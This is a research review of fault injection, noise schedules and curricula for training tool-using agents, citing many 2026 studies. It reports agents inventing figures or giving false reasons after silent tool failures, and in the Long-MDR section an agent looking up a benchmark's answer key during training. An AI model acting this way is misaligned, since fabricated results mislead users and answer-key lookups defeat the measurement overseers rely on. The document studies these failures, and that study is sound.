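An agent that learns from its own errors still gets little practice with broken tools if the tools in training always work. Developers can provide this practice by injecting faults during training as well as in tests. In the booking example, the developer might make the code search time out or make the test runner return an old report. The choice of faults affects what the agent learns. For example, an agent that encounters only brief outages may learn to repeat every failed call.

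### The choices

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Kind of fault | Timeout, refused login, renamed parameter, missing data, wrong data and so on |
| Signal | Explicit (the tool returns an error message) or silent (it returns a plausible but wrong result) |
| Point in the task | Any call at random, or a call to a chosen tool |
| Duration | One call, or the rest of the attempt |
| Effect of the failed call | The call never ran, or it ran and the confirmation got lost |
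| Solvability | The same tool works again, another tool can do the job, or nothing can |

The kind of fault determines the right response. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, match each kind of error with an action. The agent should repeat the call after a dropped connection, change it after an error that names a bad value, and tell the user after a refused permission. Some errors, such as a missing file, have no single right response. Even in the simplest case, a temporary error, five of the six open models in one comparison repeated the call at most 37% of the time.

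An agent only gets practice with a fault that it runs into. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) attached two kinds of fault to tools that the reference solution uses, but in more than a quarter of attempts the agents never triggered them. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead attaches the fault to a group of interchangeable tools, so that whichever one the agent calls first fails and the others keep working. With silent faults, the developer also has to check that the agent can discover the error, because an agent can't learn to spot an error that nothing reveals. He and colleagues point out that evidence against a false result may appear too late or never.

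A timeout doesn't show whether the request went through. If a payment tool charges a card and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, repeating the call charges the customer twice. *UndoBench* (2026) distinguishes five points at which a change can fail, including before it starts, midway through, and after it takes effect but before the agent hears back. Its main test uses the lost confirmation. If failed calls in training never take effect, the agent may learn that repeating a failed call is always safe.

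The developer also has to decide how often tools fail. In their trip-planning experiments, Wu and colleagues made tools return a "not available" error at random while training a 3-billion-parameter agent. Failure rates up to 5% per call barely changed the agent's success with working tools, but a rate of 10% clearly lowered it. With about nine calls per attempt, roughly 38% of attempts include at least one fault at the 5% rate, and 62% do at the 10% rate. The researchers tested the agents only with working tools, so the experiment shows how much training with faults hurts normal performance, but not how much it helps agents handle faults.

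### Why silent faults matter

Kraishan analysed 1,310 attempts by six models at 24 multi-step tasks, with one fault injected into each attempt. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of attempts with an explicit fault and 58.8% with a silent one. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases when the call had worked. Detection rates for the three kinds of explicit fault (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) were within one percentage point, which suggests that the agents were responding to the error message. In a test with two models, an extra instruction to check every result didn't improve detection.

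Zhu and colleagues tested nine models with faults that differed in signal and duration. The table shows how often the agents recovered, averaged over the models, when the prompt warned them that tools might fail.

| | Fault affects one call | Fault lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

A silent fault that affects one call should be easy to fix, since calling the tool again returns the right result, but the agent has no obvious reason to call it again. How long a fault lasts also matters, because an agent that meets a lasting explicit fault has to find another way to do the task or stop.

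Agents that miss a silent fault may invent an answer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files and databases. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of the 525 runs with faults ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Faults that returned partial data led to invented answers in 38% of runs, compared with 15% for refused permissions. When they kept the tool and the point of failure the same and changed only the content returned, invented answers fell from 35% with misleading partial data to 16% with an explicit refusal.

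Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even sharper contrast in a simpler test, in which the model had to look up one value and the tool never returned it. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model invented a value or gave a false reason for not giving one. Gemini 2.5 Flash never answered dishonestly when the tool reported an error, but it did so 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success with the value redacted. Requiring the model to state first whether the retrieval had worked cut dishonest answers across all fault types from 14.1% to 0.9%.

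Kaynar and colleagues had less success with a prompt that told agents never to invent values. It lowered invented answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but didn't help when data was partial. The two results may differ because the model could see that a redacted value was unusable, whereas a partial table looks complete. A prompt can get an agent to admit a failure it can see, but to catch faulty data that looks plausible, the agent has to compare the result with something else, such as a row count. Training on silent faults would have to teach that habit.

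Silent faults also occur in ordinary use. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the existing tool collection ToolUniverse, describes them as a property of the whole chain between agent and tool. A fault may therefore lie in the software that connects the two, and a developer who injects faults only into the tools would miss such faults.

### Bench2Robust: nine faults and three scenarios

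Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, built a layer that sits between an agent and its tools, and used it for both testing and training. Each call has a 60% chance of working normally. Otherwise the layer injects one of nine faults:

| Fault | What the agent sees | Chance per call |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | A message that the request timed out | 6% |
| Rate limit | A message that there were too many requests | 5% |
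| Server error | A message that the service failed | 5% |
| Malformed response | Garbled output | 4% |
| Login error | A message that access is refused | 3% |
| Changed interface | A message that a field is unknown or missing | 3% |
| Partial data (silent) | Important fields are empty | 5% |
| Outdated data (silent) | An old status, such as "pending" for a delivered order | 4% |
| Wrong data (silent) | Numbers that are off by 10–25% | 5% |

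An explicit fault stops the call from running, so repeating it is safe. When a fault is silent, the call runs and only the reported result is wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't simulate calls that take effect but whose confirmation is lost. They also describe the 40% fault rate as a stress test, not an estimate of how often real tools fail. At that rate, an attempt with ten calls would avoid faults only 0.6% of the time.

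Random faults alone can reward blind retrying. The layer allows at most five random faults per attempt and two in a row on the same tool, so the third call always works. An agent that repeats every failed call will get past any error message, even if it would also keep retrying a tool that was permanently unavailable. Another agent might sensibly switch to a different tool, hit a second random fault there and score worse, so the success rate partly measures luck.

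Chen and colleagues therefore assign each training attempt to one of three scenarios:

- **Retry works.** Random faults occur, but every tool remains available.
- **Another tool is needed.** The layer blocks one of the tools that could do a necessary job, and the block lasts for the whole attempt. To provide alternatives in the shop tasks, the researchers added five tools, such as one that finds a product by name instead of by number.
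- **Nothing works.** The layer blocks every route to a solution, so the agent should hand the task to a person.

### The reward and the schedule

A completed task earns e × p, where e rewards efficiency and p penalises repetition. An unfinished task earns 0.3 × p × the share of the required actions that the agent carried out. For an attempt of n turns,

e = max(0.3, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − 12))

The factor p is normally 1, but falls to 0.5 after three identical calls and to 0 after four. A success in 20 turns with no repetition earns 0.84, and a failure with three of four required actions done earns 0.225. Without partial credit, every attempt would have earned the same reward on 38% of the training tasks. The repetition penalty can also lower the reward for a sensible retry, because a call that fails twice at random will work the third time, but the third identical call halves the reward.

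Training moves through five phases:

| Phase | Practises | Random faults allowed | Retry / switch / nothing works | Moves on when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrying | 2 | 100 / 0 / 0% | Average reward stays above 0.25 for three rounds |
| 2 | Finding other tools | 2 | 80 / 20 / 0% | The agent switches tools, and succeeds, more than 25% of the time |
| 3 | Switching | 5 | 60 / 40 / 0% | Same as phase 2 |
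| 4 | Stopping | 5 | 40 / 50 / 10% | The agent hands over in more than half of the unsolvable attempts, without getting slower or worse at the others |
| 5 | All three | 5 | 30 / 45 / 25% | Training ends if the agent hands over too often |

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 937 customer-service tasks in a simulated shop, using a variant of GRPO. The untrained model recovered too rarely to provide useful examples, so they added recovery guidance to its prompt during training. This guidance, called Bayesian Tool Memory, lists alternative tools and gives rules, such as to retry at least once and to hand over only after trying every route. It also estimates, for each tool and error, how often attempts still succeeded after that error. For example, if 12 of 20 earlier attempts succeeded after a search tool timed out, the estimate is about 60%.

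Each training task gets 16 attempts, eight with working tools and eight with faults, and training compares all 16 with each other. This brings back some of the luck that the scenarios remove, since one attempt can beat another only because its tools worked.

### Results

Before training, Chen and colleagues tested seven models on ten sets of tasks. Faults lowered success in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 points. The main experiment then tested the trained agents on 402 solvable shop tasks they had never seen. The 4B figures are averages over five test runs.

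| Agent | Working tools | Faults, original tools | Faults, with added alternative tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| 4B, guidance only | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| 4B, training only | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| 4B, both | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |
| 8B, untrained | 58.3% | 33.3% | 39.4% |
| 8B, guidance only | 57.2% | 39.3% | 41.2% |
| 8B, training only | 56.8% | 37.4% | 42.2% |
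| 8B, both | 59.4% | 41.4% | 44.6% |

With the original tools, training raised the 4B agent's success under faults by 6.3 points and guidance raised it by 16.8. Together they recovered a little under half of the 44 points lost to faults, and success with working tools stayed near 64%. The 6.3-point gain is well outside the variation between test runs, but it comes from a single training run. The 8B agent showed a similar pattern with smaller gains. Its figures come from one test run, in which differences under about 7 points could be due to chance.

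Guidance and training together raised the 4B agent's success by 23 to 29 points on each of the six explicit kinds of fault but by only 6 to 13 points on the silent ones. On wrong data, guidance alone lowered success from 33.8% to 29.2%, and adding training raised it to 39.8%. Training may therefore have taught the agent something about checking numbers that the guidance lacked, although these are single estimates and most attempts probably contained several faults.

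The gains shrink when faults are rarer. With a 5% chance of a fault per call, training and guidance together raised success from 53.2% to 62.2%, a gain of 9 points, compared with 22 points at the 40% rate in the same series of tests. Training and guidance also make the agent more expensive to run. Under faults with the original tools, token use rose from about 70,000 to 117,000 per attempt, partly because the untrained agent tended to give up early. In one example, it transferred the customer to a person after a single garbled response, although another tool could have identified the customer.

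Little of what the agent learned in the shop carried over to other domains. Without guidance, the trained agent scored 2.7 points higher than the untrained one on airline tasks, 1.5 points higher on the Berkeley function-calling tasks and 0.9 points higher on telecom tasks. All three gains are small enough to be chance, and the telecom gain is only one task in 114. Guidance written for airline tasks helped more, raising the untrained agent's success on them by 5.9 points.

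### Guidance gained more than training

PALADIN showed the same pattern, as looking up recovery actions helped far more than recovery training did. Woo and colleagues also improved recovery without training, by following each failed call with a note describing the error and the right response. The notes raised success on Zhu and colleagues' tasks with explicit errors by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had no measurable effect on Kraishan's tasks, which include silent faults.

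Bench2Robust's guidance helps mainly by giving the agent facts about its tools. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, the rules and the list of alternative tools raised success under faults from 23.2% to 33.7%, while the recovery estimates alone raised it only to 24.9%. An agent can't learn from shop tasks which airline tool can replace another, so someone has to write a new list for each domain, and the agent has to read it in every attempt.

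The main results probably overstate what guidance would achieve in deployment. During testing, the system updated its recovery estimates after every task based on whether the agent succeeded, and a deployed agent often won't get that information. With the estimates fixed, success on the full task set was 37.8% instead of 41.6%, so most of the gain remained.

The comparison also doesn't show how much the three scenarios contributed, because Chen and colleagues trained no agent on random faults alone and none on the same scenarios without guidance. An agent that always had guidance in training may have learned to rely on it, in which case 6.3 points could understate what training can achieve. Guidance needs no training, so a developer can add it first and then measure how much fault training adds. For the 4B agent with the original tools, fault training added 3.9 points.

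### Practising stopping without a reward for it

When nothing works, the agent should stop and say so, but the Bench2Robust reward gives it no more credit for handing the task over than for inventing a result. Either attempt scores at most 0.3. Because training also compares these attempts with ones in which the tools worked, an agent that stops correctly will usually score below the successes and get negative credit.

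The instruction to stop came from the prompt, and the unsolvable attempts gave the agent practice in following it. The agent handed over 23.7% of attempts before the unsolvable scenario appeared and 33.3% in later phases. This increase doesn't show whether it stopped in the right cases, and the final test had no unsolvable tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the agent learned when to stop.

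Chen and colleagues left out a reward for stopping because it might teach the agent to give up too soon. A rough calculation supports their concern. In the last phase, 45% of attempts need another tool and 25% are unsolvable, so an agent that hits a blocked tool faces an unsolvable task at least 36% of the time. If it succeeds on 40% of the solvable tasks, carrying on earns about 0.26 on average, ignoring partial credit. With a reward of 1 for correct stopping, quitting at the first blocked tool would earn 0.36. A reward of 0.5 would lower that to 0.18, making it better to carry on. The developer could also reward stopping only after the agent has tried every alternative.

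Both rewards depend on knowing which tasks are unsolvable. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) creates unsolvable tasks by removing the tools they depend on. People checked 283 of these tasks and confirmed that over 94% were impossible. On the remaining few percent, a reward for stopping would teach the agent to give up on tasks it could have finished. *AgentAbstain* (2026) treats acting and stopping as a trade-off and tests them on paired tasks. A developer could train on similar pairs, one solvable and one not, so that the agent can't maximize its reward by always stopping or always continuing.

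## Scheduling the faults as the agent improves

After choosing which faults to inject, a developer has to decide how many. Too few give the agent little practice, but with too many it may never succeed, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. The right number also changes during training, because faults the agent can't handle at first become manageable later.

Suppose the booking agent makes ten tool calls per attempt, succeeds 60% of the time when its tools work, and fails whenever it leaves a fault unrepaired. The table shows how often a group of eight attempts contains at least one success and at least one failure.

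| Chance of a fault per call | Attempts that meet a fault | Mixed groups if the agent repairs 30% of faults | Mixed groups if it repairs 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 99% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | 68% | 98% |
| 40% | 99% | 17% | 91% |

At a 1% fault rate, the agent can learn from almost every group, but only one attempt in ten involves a fault. At 40%, the weaker agent learns from only one group in six, while the stronger one learns from nine in ten. An agent that started training at 40% might never become strong enough for that rate to be useful.

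### From robotics to tool-using agents

The idea of varying training conditions comes from robotics. Robots trained in simulation often fail on real hardware because simulators get details such as friction wrong. In *domain randomization*, developers vary these details at random during training so that the real world is more likely to fall within the range the robot has practised on. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) cites work on this method from 2017 onwards. Early versions used fixed ranges set by hand. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes an automatic version, which starts from a single simulated environment and widens the ranges as the robot improves. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies domain randomization to agents that use tools.

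The automatic version adjusts one setting at a time. For example, it holds friction at the edge of its current range and averages the robot's performance there over several runs. The range widens if the average is above an upper threshold, narrows if it is below a lower one, and otherwise stays the same. In simulated tests of a robot hand turning a block to one target position after another, this method learned faster than training at any of four fixed levels of variation, and higher fixed levels took longer to learn. On the real hand, a robot trained this way averaged 13.3 targets in a row, compared with 2.7 for one trained for the same time on hand-set ranges. Each average comes from only ten trials.

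### Fixed fault rates

In the trip-planning experiment described earlier, Wu and colleagues kept the fault rate constant, and training at 10% lowered success with working tools. The training reward also rose more slowly and varied more, which they attribute to a shortage of successful attempts. That is plausible, because the agent solved only about 12% of tasks when reinforcement learning began. If faults halved that success rate, the share of groups with both a success and a failure would fall from 65% to 40%. The actual loss of training signal was probably smaller, since the reward gave some partial credit.

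Some agents can learn at fault rates above 10%. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, trained a 2-billion-parameter agent on simulated back-office tasks, such as cancelling orders, with a constant 25% chance of a fault on each tool call. On a test with the same faults, the agent succeeded 61.8% of the time, compared with 56.4% for an agent trained with working tools. The tasks were easier than trip planning, and the agent trained with working tools solved about 90% of them when nothing failed. The agent trained with faults therefore probably still succeeded often enough to learn. A developer should set the fault rate according to how often the agent succeeds under it.

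### LongCat: raising the noise as the gap closes

The Chinese company Meituan used a schedule on a much larger model, with 560 billion parameters. Its *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes two kinds of noise. *Instruction noise* makes users' requests ambiguous or inconsistent in style. *Tool noise* makes tools fail, give inconsistent responses or return partial results. The team kept every task solvable so that the reward wouldn't penalise an agent for failing at an impossible one.

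The team measures robustness as the gap between the model's performance on the same task in perfect and imperfect environments. Training starts with mild noise. When the model is robust enough at the current level, the team makes the noise more difficult and more varied. The technical report doesn't specify how small the gap has to be.

The table shows average scores over four attempts on two sets of customer-service and everyday tasks, with and without noise.

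| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench with noise | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| τ²-bench | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-bench with noise | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

Training with noise raised scores under noise by 7.2 and 4.9 points compared with training without it, and didn't lower the normal scores. The team didn't compare its schedule with a constant level of noise, so the gains could come from the noise alone.

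The gap is also a flawed measure of robustness, because a model that scores low without noise can't drop far when noise is added. On VitaBench, the gap was 3.7 points before reinforcement learning, 15.3 after training without noise and 8.8 after training with it. By this measure, the original model was the most robust of the three, although it had by far the lowest score under noise.

### NoisyAgent: mixing normal and noisy attempts

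Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, describe a similar method in more detail. Some of them work at Meituan, and they are a different team from the one behind Bench2Robust. Their method, NoisyAgent, works as follows:

1. The agent makes many attempts at each task. All of them are normal at first, and noisy attempts later make up at most half.
2. In the noisy attempts, a 72-billion-parameter language model alters what the agent sees. Users may be vague, contradict themselves or add irrelevant details. Tools may fail, cut their output short, give wrong information or return too much.
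3. For each kind of noise, the system subtracts the success rate of the noisy attempts from that of the normal ones.
4. If the gap is below 5 percentage points, the system makes that noise harder and applies it to more attempts.
5. Training calculates advantages separately for the normal and noisy attempts.

The last step compares normal and noisy attempts in separate groups, which changes how much credit the agent gets for each result. Suppose the agent succeeds in three of four normal attempts and one of four noisy ones. If training compared all eight together, every success would get an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. With separate groups, a normal success gets +0.58 and a noisy success gets +1.73, three times as much. A noisy failure gets only −0.58, because most noisy attempts failed.

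Separate groups still leave some luck among the noisy attempts, since one may get worse faults than another. Sakib calls the share of reward variation that comes from faults the *luck share*. It was 33–38% before training and 44–53% after 100 training steps. To remove this luck, he gave all eight attempts at a task the same faults at the same calls. Average success on the noisy test rose from 61.8% to 66.8%, with gains of 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points in the three pairs of training runs. But the method missed his preregistered target for learning speed, and 52–54% of groups ended with identical rewards, compared with about 13% when each attempt had its own faults.

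### What NoisyAgent gained

Chen and colleagues trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters and tested them in six domains, including retail, airlines and food delivery. The table gives the average success rate over the domains. The agents trained without noise used the same reinforcement-learning method that NoisyAgent builds on.

| Agent | Normal conditions | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 19.3% | 14.9% |
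| 8B, trained without noise | 28.6% | 22.1% |
| 8B, NoisyAgent | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| 32B, untrained | 28.7% | 21.5% |
| 32B, trained without noise | 35.9% | 27.5% |
| 32B, NoisyAgent | 37.7% | 32.1% |

NoisyAgent raised success by about 4 to 5 points under noise and by 1 to 2 points in normal conditions. It had the highest average score in every domain at both model sizes, but the six domains appear to share one trained agent per size, so this is weaker evidence than twelve independent results. Many of the people who developed NoisyAgent also built the noisy benchmark, and its kinds of noise resemble those used in training.

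The untrained agent often understood the task but didn't finish it. In one retail example, a customer asked to return a keyboard and a mouse. The untrained agent found both orders and got the customer's confirmation, then began recommending desk lamps and never processed the returns. Under noise, NoisyAgent solved 23 retail tasks that the untrained agent didn't. In 78% of them, the untrained agent gathered all the necessary information but never took the final action.

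Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and tested the 8B agent on food delivery to see which parts mattered.

| Version | Normal conditions | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 22.25% | 21.50% |
| Constant difficulty instead of a schedule | 21.50% | 20.00% |
| No noise | 21.25% | 16.00% |
| Noise in every attempt | 14.75% | 13.25% |

Removing the schedule lowered the score by 0.75 points in normal conditions and 1.5 points with noise. Judging by the scores, the test probably had 100 tasks with four attempts each, so differences that small could easily be chance. Adding noise to every attempt did much more harm. Even on the noisy test, that agent did worse than one trained without any noise. It also had no normal attempts to measure the gap with, so the schedule may not have worked properly. Keeping some attempts normal seems to matter far more than the schedule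 for this task.

### Working through a schedule

This example applies NoisyAgent's rule to the booking agent, using made-up numbers. Every 20 training steps, the developer measures the agent's success rate with working tools and with faults, and raises the fault rate if the gap between them is below 5 points. The gap can also shrink because the agent has become worse with working tools, as at step 100 in the table. So the developer adds a second rule that lowers the fault rate if success with working tools falls more than 10 points below its best value.

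| Step | Fault rate per call | Success with working tools | Success with faults | Gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 50% | 47% | 3 points | Raise to 5% |
| 40 | 5% | 54% | 40% | 14 points | Hold |
| 60 | 5% | 57% | 53% | 4 points | Raise to 10% |
| 80 | 10% | 56% | 33% | 23 points | Hold |
| 100 | 10% | 43% | 40% | 3 points | Lower to 5% |
| 120 | 5% | 58% | 55% | 3 points | Raise to 8% |

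The schedule also needs a minimum success rate before the first increase in noise. In NoisyAgent's tests, the untrained 8B model's success rates with and without noise already differed by less than 5 points in four of the six domains. In travel booking, it succeeded 1.75% of the time in normal conditions and 0.75% with noise. A rule based only on this gap would have raised the noise for an agent that could hardly do the task.

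A developer can avoid this problem by controlling the success rate directly. *DenoiseRL* (2026) does this for reasoning problems, where the model has to continue from part of a failed solution. The method lengthens that part when the model recovers more often than a target rate and shortens it when the model recovers less often. It sets the length separately for each problem, so a hard problem doesn't limit the length used for an easy one. Bench2Robust's phases also depend on more than one measurement.

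Chance can trigger an increase in noise too early if the developer measures the gap on too few attempts. Near 50% success, it takes about 770 attempts of each kind to measure the gap to within 5 points. The batch size in NoisyAgent's appendix allows at most 256 of each, though the main text gives a batch four times as large. With 256 of each, a true gap of 10 points would look smaller than 5 about 13% of the time. If the system checked after every step, it would have a 50% chance of raising the noise too early within five steps. Averaging the gap over several steps before each decision would reduce this risk.

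### Signs of a bad schedule

The training reward is a poor guide to whether a schedule is working, because it falls when the fault rate rises, even if the agent is improving. A developer should also test the agent regularly under two fixed conditions, one with working tools and one with a constant fault rate. Chen and colleagues tested NoisyAgent with and without noise every five steps. Its performance dipped slightly when noise first appeared, then overtook that of the agent trained without noise. A short dip is therefore not a reason to lower the fault rate.

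If the faults are too frequent, success with working tools stays below that of a comparison run without faults, and the curves become more erratic, as they did for Wu and colleagues at the 10% rate. The share of groups in which every attempt fails should also rise. If the faults are too mild, success with working tools stays close to that of the comparison run, but success on a harder constant test improves no faster than in that run.

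Repetition is another warning sign. In the Bench2Robust experiments, Chen and colleagues found that training collapsed within 25 to 30 rounds, with more than 80% repetition, unless they penalised the agent for moving too far from its reference model. Lowering the fault rate may not prevent this collapse, so a developer who sees repetition rising should check the penalty as well as the schedule.

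## Moving from short tasks to long ones

A developer can lengthen the training tasks gradually, as with faults. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time and never repairs an error completes a 20-step task 12% of the time and a 50-step task 0.5% of the time. The table also shows how often a group of eight attempts contains both a success and a failure, because GRPO learns nothing from a group whose attempts all succeed or all fail.

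| Steps in the task | Success rate | Groups of eight with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 98% |
| 10 | 35% | 97% |
| 20 | 12% | 65% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.02% |

On 50-step tasks, the agent learns from one group in 25. If it first practised on five-step tasks until it got 98% of its steps right, it would complete 36% of the 50-step tasks and could learn from almost every group. But this assumes that a long task is a series of short ones, and the estimate fails if long tasks need skills that short ones don't exercise.

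Researchers have tried four ways around the problem. They join short problems into chains, raise the limit on turns or time, start the agent close to the goal, or reward it for reaching points along the way.

### Joining short problems into chains

*H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) builds long problems by chaining questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, so that each answer is used in the next question. In one chain, the first question asks how much a babysitter earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour. The second asks how much more money a buyer still needs for a wallet that costs ten times her earnings. The third uses that number as the length in pages of a letter that a man sends to two friends twice a week, and asks how many pages he writes in a year. The answers are 10, 5 and 1,040, and the verifier checks only the last one. The model writes the whole solution in a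 single reply, without tools.

The untrained model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains and 56.7% of three-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1% and 20.1%. Motwani and colleagues therefore write the chance of solving problem j, given that the earlier ones were solved, as p·σⱼ, where p is the success rate on a single problem. The factor σⱼ, at most 1, measures how well the model finds and reuses earlier answers at position j. For the untrained model, σ₂ was about 0.51.

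Training ran in five stages of 200 steps each, starting with single problems and adding one problem to the chain at each stage, up to five. The researchers compared this curriculum with three other ways of using the same amount of computing power.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% |
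| Five-problem chains only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% |
| Random mixture of lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum from 1 to 5 | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% |

Training on single problems raised p without helping on chains, which supports the idea that chains require a separate skill. Oddly, training on the mixture did much worse than no training. Too few successes can't explain this, since a fifth of the mixture was single problems that the model mostly solved. That run may have become unstable, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. In the trip-planning experiments described earlier, a mixture of easy and hard tasks beat training on either alone, so one failed mixture is weak evidence that tasks must be trained in order of length.

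The researchers also prove, for a simplified model, that a curriculum needs far less data than training directly at full length. In direct training, the batch of attempts has to grow in proportion to 1 divided by the success rate. If the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, that is about 190 attempts per success at 50 steps and about 38,000 at 100 steps. In the curriculum, the agent moves on once it gets the newest step right often enough to reach the final target. For a target of 50% success, it needs 98.6% on each step of a 50-step task and 99.3% on each step of a 100-step task. The batch grows in proportion to 1 divided by the remaining error rate. That ratio is about 73 for the 50-step task and 145 for the 100-step task. The proof assumes that the agent doesn't forget earlier steps and that practice on shorter chains can't improve σ at later positions.

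Long problems usually cost more to collect than short ones. In another experiment, curricula with somewhat fewer long chains and more short ones reached about the same accuracy but needed more training.

### Allowing more turns or more time

A smaller turn budget doesn't shorten the task. If the booking repair needs 40 turns, every attempt fails under a 25-turn budget, and a pass/fail verifier then gives the agent nothing to learn from. The two main experiments on growing budgets avoid this by giving partial credit.

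In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent that answers questions about images by searching the web. They limited the agent to 25 turns for the first five training steps, 50 for the next ten and 75 for the last ten. Each step used 512 attempts, and a language model scored each answer between 0 and 1. During the first five steps, a stronger model also guided the agent by rating the words it had written, a method called on-policy distillation. After step 20 the agent's entropy collapsed, so they resumed from that checkpoint with a lower learning rate and a stronger reward for varied output.

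The average number of tool calls per attempt rose from 14.3 in the first five training steps to 21.7 in the last five. This was still below the original budget of 25, so the larger budgets mattered only for a minority of attempts. But they slowed training, with the time to collect attempts for each step rising from about 15 minutes at first to 25 minutes on average afterwards.

The main evidence for growing the budget is a comparison run that had 75 turns from the start. Its early scores on BrowseComp-V³, a benchmark of image-based web research, were close to those of a 25-turn run, but then they fell. Each condition was run only once. The 75-turn run also kept the stronger model's guidance on, whereas the main run switched it off after five steps. A 25-turn run that kept the guidance on for ten steps got worse too, so the guidance may have caused the decline. Tang and colleagues would need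 a run with 75 turns throughout and guidance only at the start to show that the budget matters.

The main run's rising scores are also hard to attribute. The agent scored 42.3% in its last validation test, with 75 turns, but 35.7% in the final evaluation, with 50 turns. The entropy reward also changed in the same period.

A larger budget also gives the agent more chances to take shortcuts. In one 75-turn training attempt, which the paper prints in full, the agent was asked to count the life rings beside a hotel pool. It searched for the benchmark it thought the question came from and opened pages on GitHub and Hugging Face to look for the answer. Its final answer was correct, and the reward had no penalty for searching for the answer key.

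In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead raised the time limit for each attempt during training, from two hours to four and then six. Their 106-billion-parameter agent reproduces machine-learning papers by writing the code, and a full attempt can take 12 hours. When time runs out, a judge model scores whatever code exists against a list of requirements. The researchers split attempts that were too long for the agent to read at once into overlapping pieces, each starting with the text of the paper being reproduced.

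| Stage | Average score on PaperBench (20 papers) |
|---|---|
| Basic supervised fine-tuning | 38.6 |
| After fine-tuning on very long demonstrations | 55.9 |
| After reinforcement learning with a 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| After the 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| After the 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

The long demonstrations added 17.3 points and raised the average attempt from 115 turns to 733. The three stages of reinforcement learning added 6.7 points. During reinforcement learning, the score rose on 14 of the 20 papers and fell on 6, and scores on single papers changed a lot. One went from 42.6 to 1.3 after the first stage and back up to 35.8 after the second. Based on this variation, the 95% margin on the 6.7-point gain is about 6.5 points. The gain could also come from more training at any time limit, because later stages followed more training and Liu and colleagues report no run with a six-hour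 limit from the start.

### Starting near the goal

If a developer already has one successful attempt at a task, the agent can practise the end of it first. In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) start the agent a few steps before the end of a recorded success. Once it finishes reliably from there, they move the starting point back by a fixed number of steps, and repeat this until the agent starts at the beginning of the task. In the booking example, the agent would first practise running the tests on a correct repair, then making the edit, then finding the function.

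This reverse stage keeps the agent close to the recorded path. A forward stage therefore starts the agent at the beginning and lets it make its own choices for a growing number of steps, which takes it into situations that aren't in the recording.

The method also divides credit between the opening and the rest of the task. The agent makes eight short openings, and the system groups the ones that reach the same situation. The agent then finishes the task twice from each distinct situation. An opening's credit is the success rate from the situation it reached, minus the average over all eight openings. A continuation's credit is its own result minus the result of the other continuation from the same situation.

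Suppose five of the eight openings end with the right date function open and three with the wrong one. Both continuations from the right function succeed, and one of the two from the wrong function succeeds. The average success rate across the openings is (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.5)/8, or 0.81, so opening the right function gets +0.19 and opening the wrong one gets −0.31. The continuation that recovered from the wrong function gets +1, and the one that failed gets −1. Ordinary GRPO would reward the wrong opening along with the recovery.

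With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method reached 90.1% on ALFWorld and 80.2% on WebShop, compared with 86.7% and 65.0% for GiGPO. The baseline figures come from other papers. The spreads come from testing one trained agent three times, so they don't include variation between training runs. Du and colleagues also tested parts of the method on WebShop.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Reverse stage only, ordinary credit | 68.8% |
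| Reverse and forward stages, ordinary credit | 74.7% |
| Both stages, divided credit in the reverse stage | 76.6% |
| Both stages, divided credit in both | 80.2% |

The full method's scores varied by 3.9 points across its three tests, so the smaller differences could be noise. The change in the agent's openings is stronger evidence that the forward stage has an effect. In the reverse stage, the average number of different situations that eight openings reached fell from 4.1 to 2.2, which suggests that the agent was learning to copy the recording. The average rose to 6.7 early in the forward stage and then settled at 4.9.

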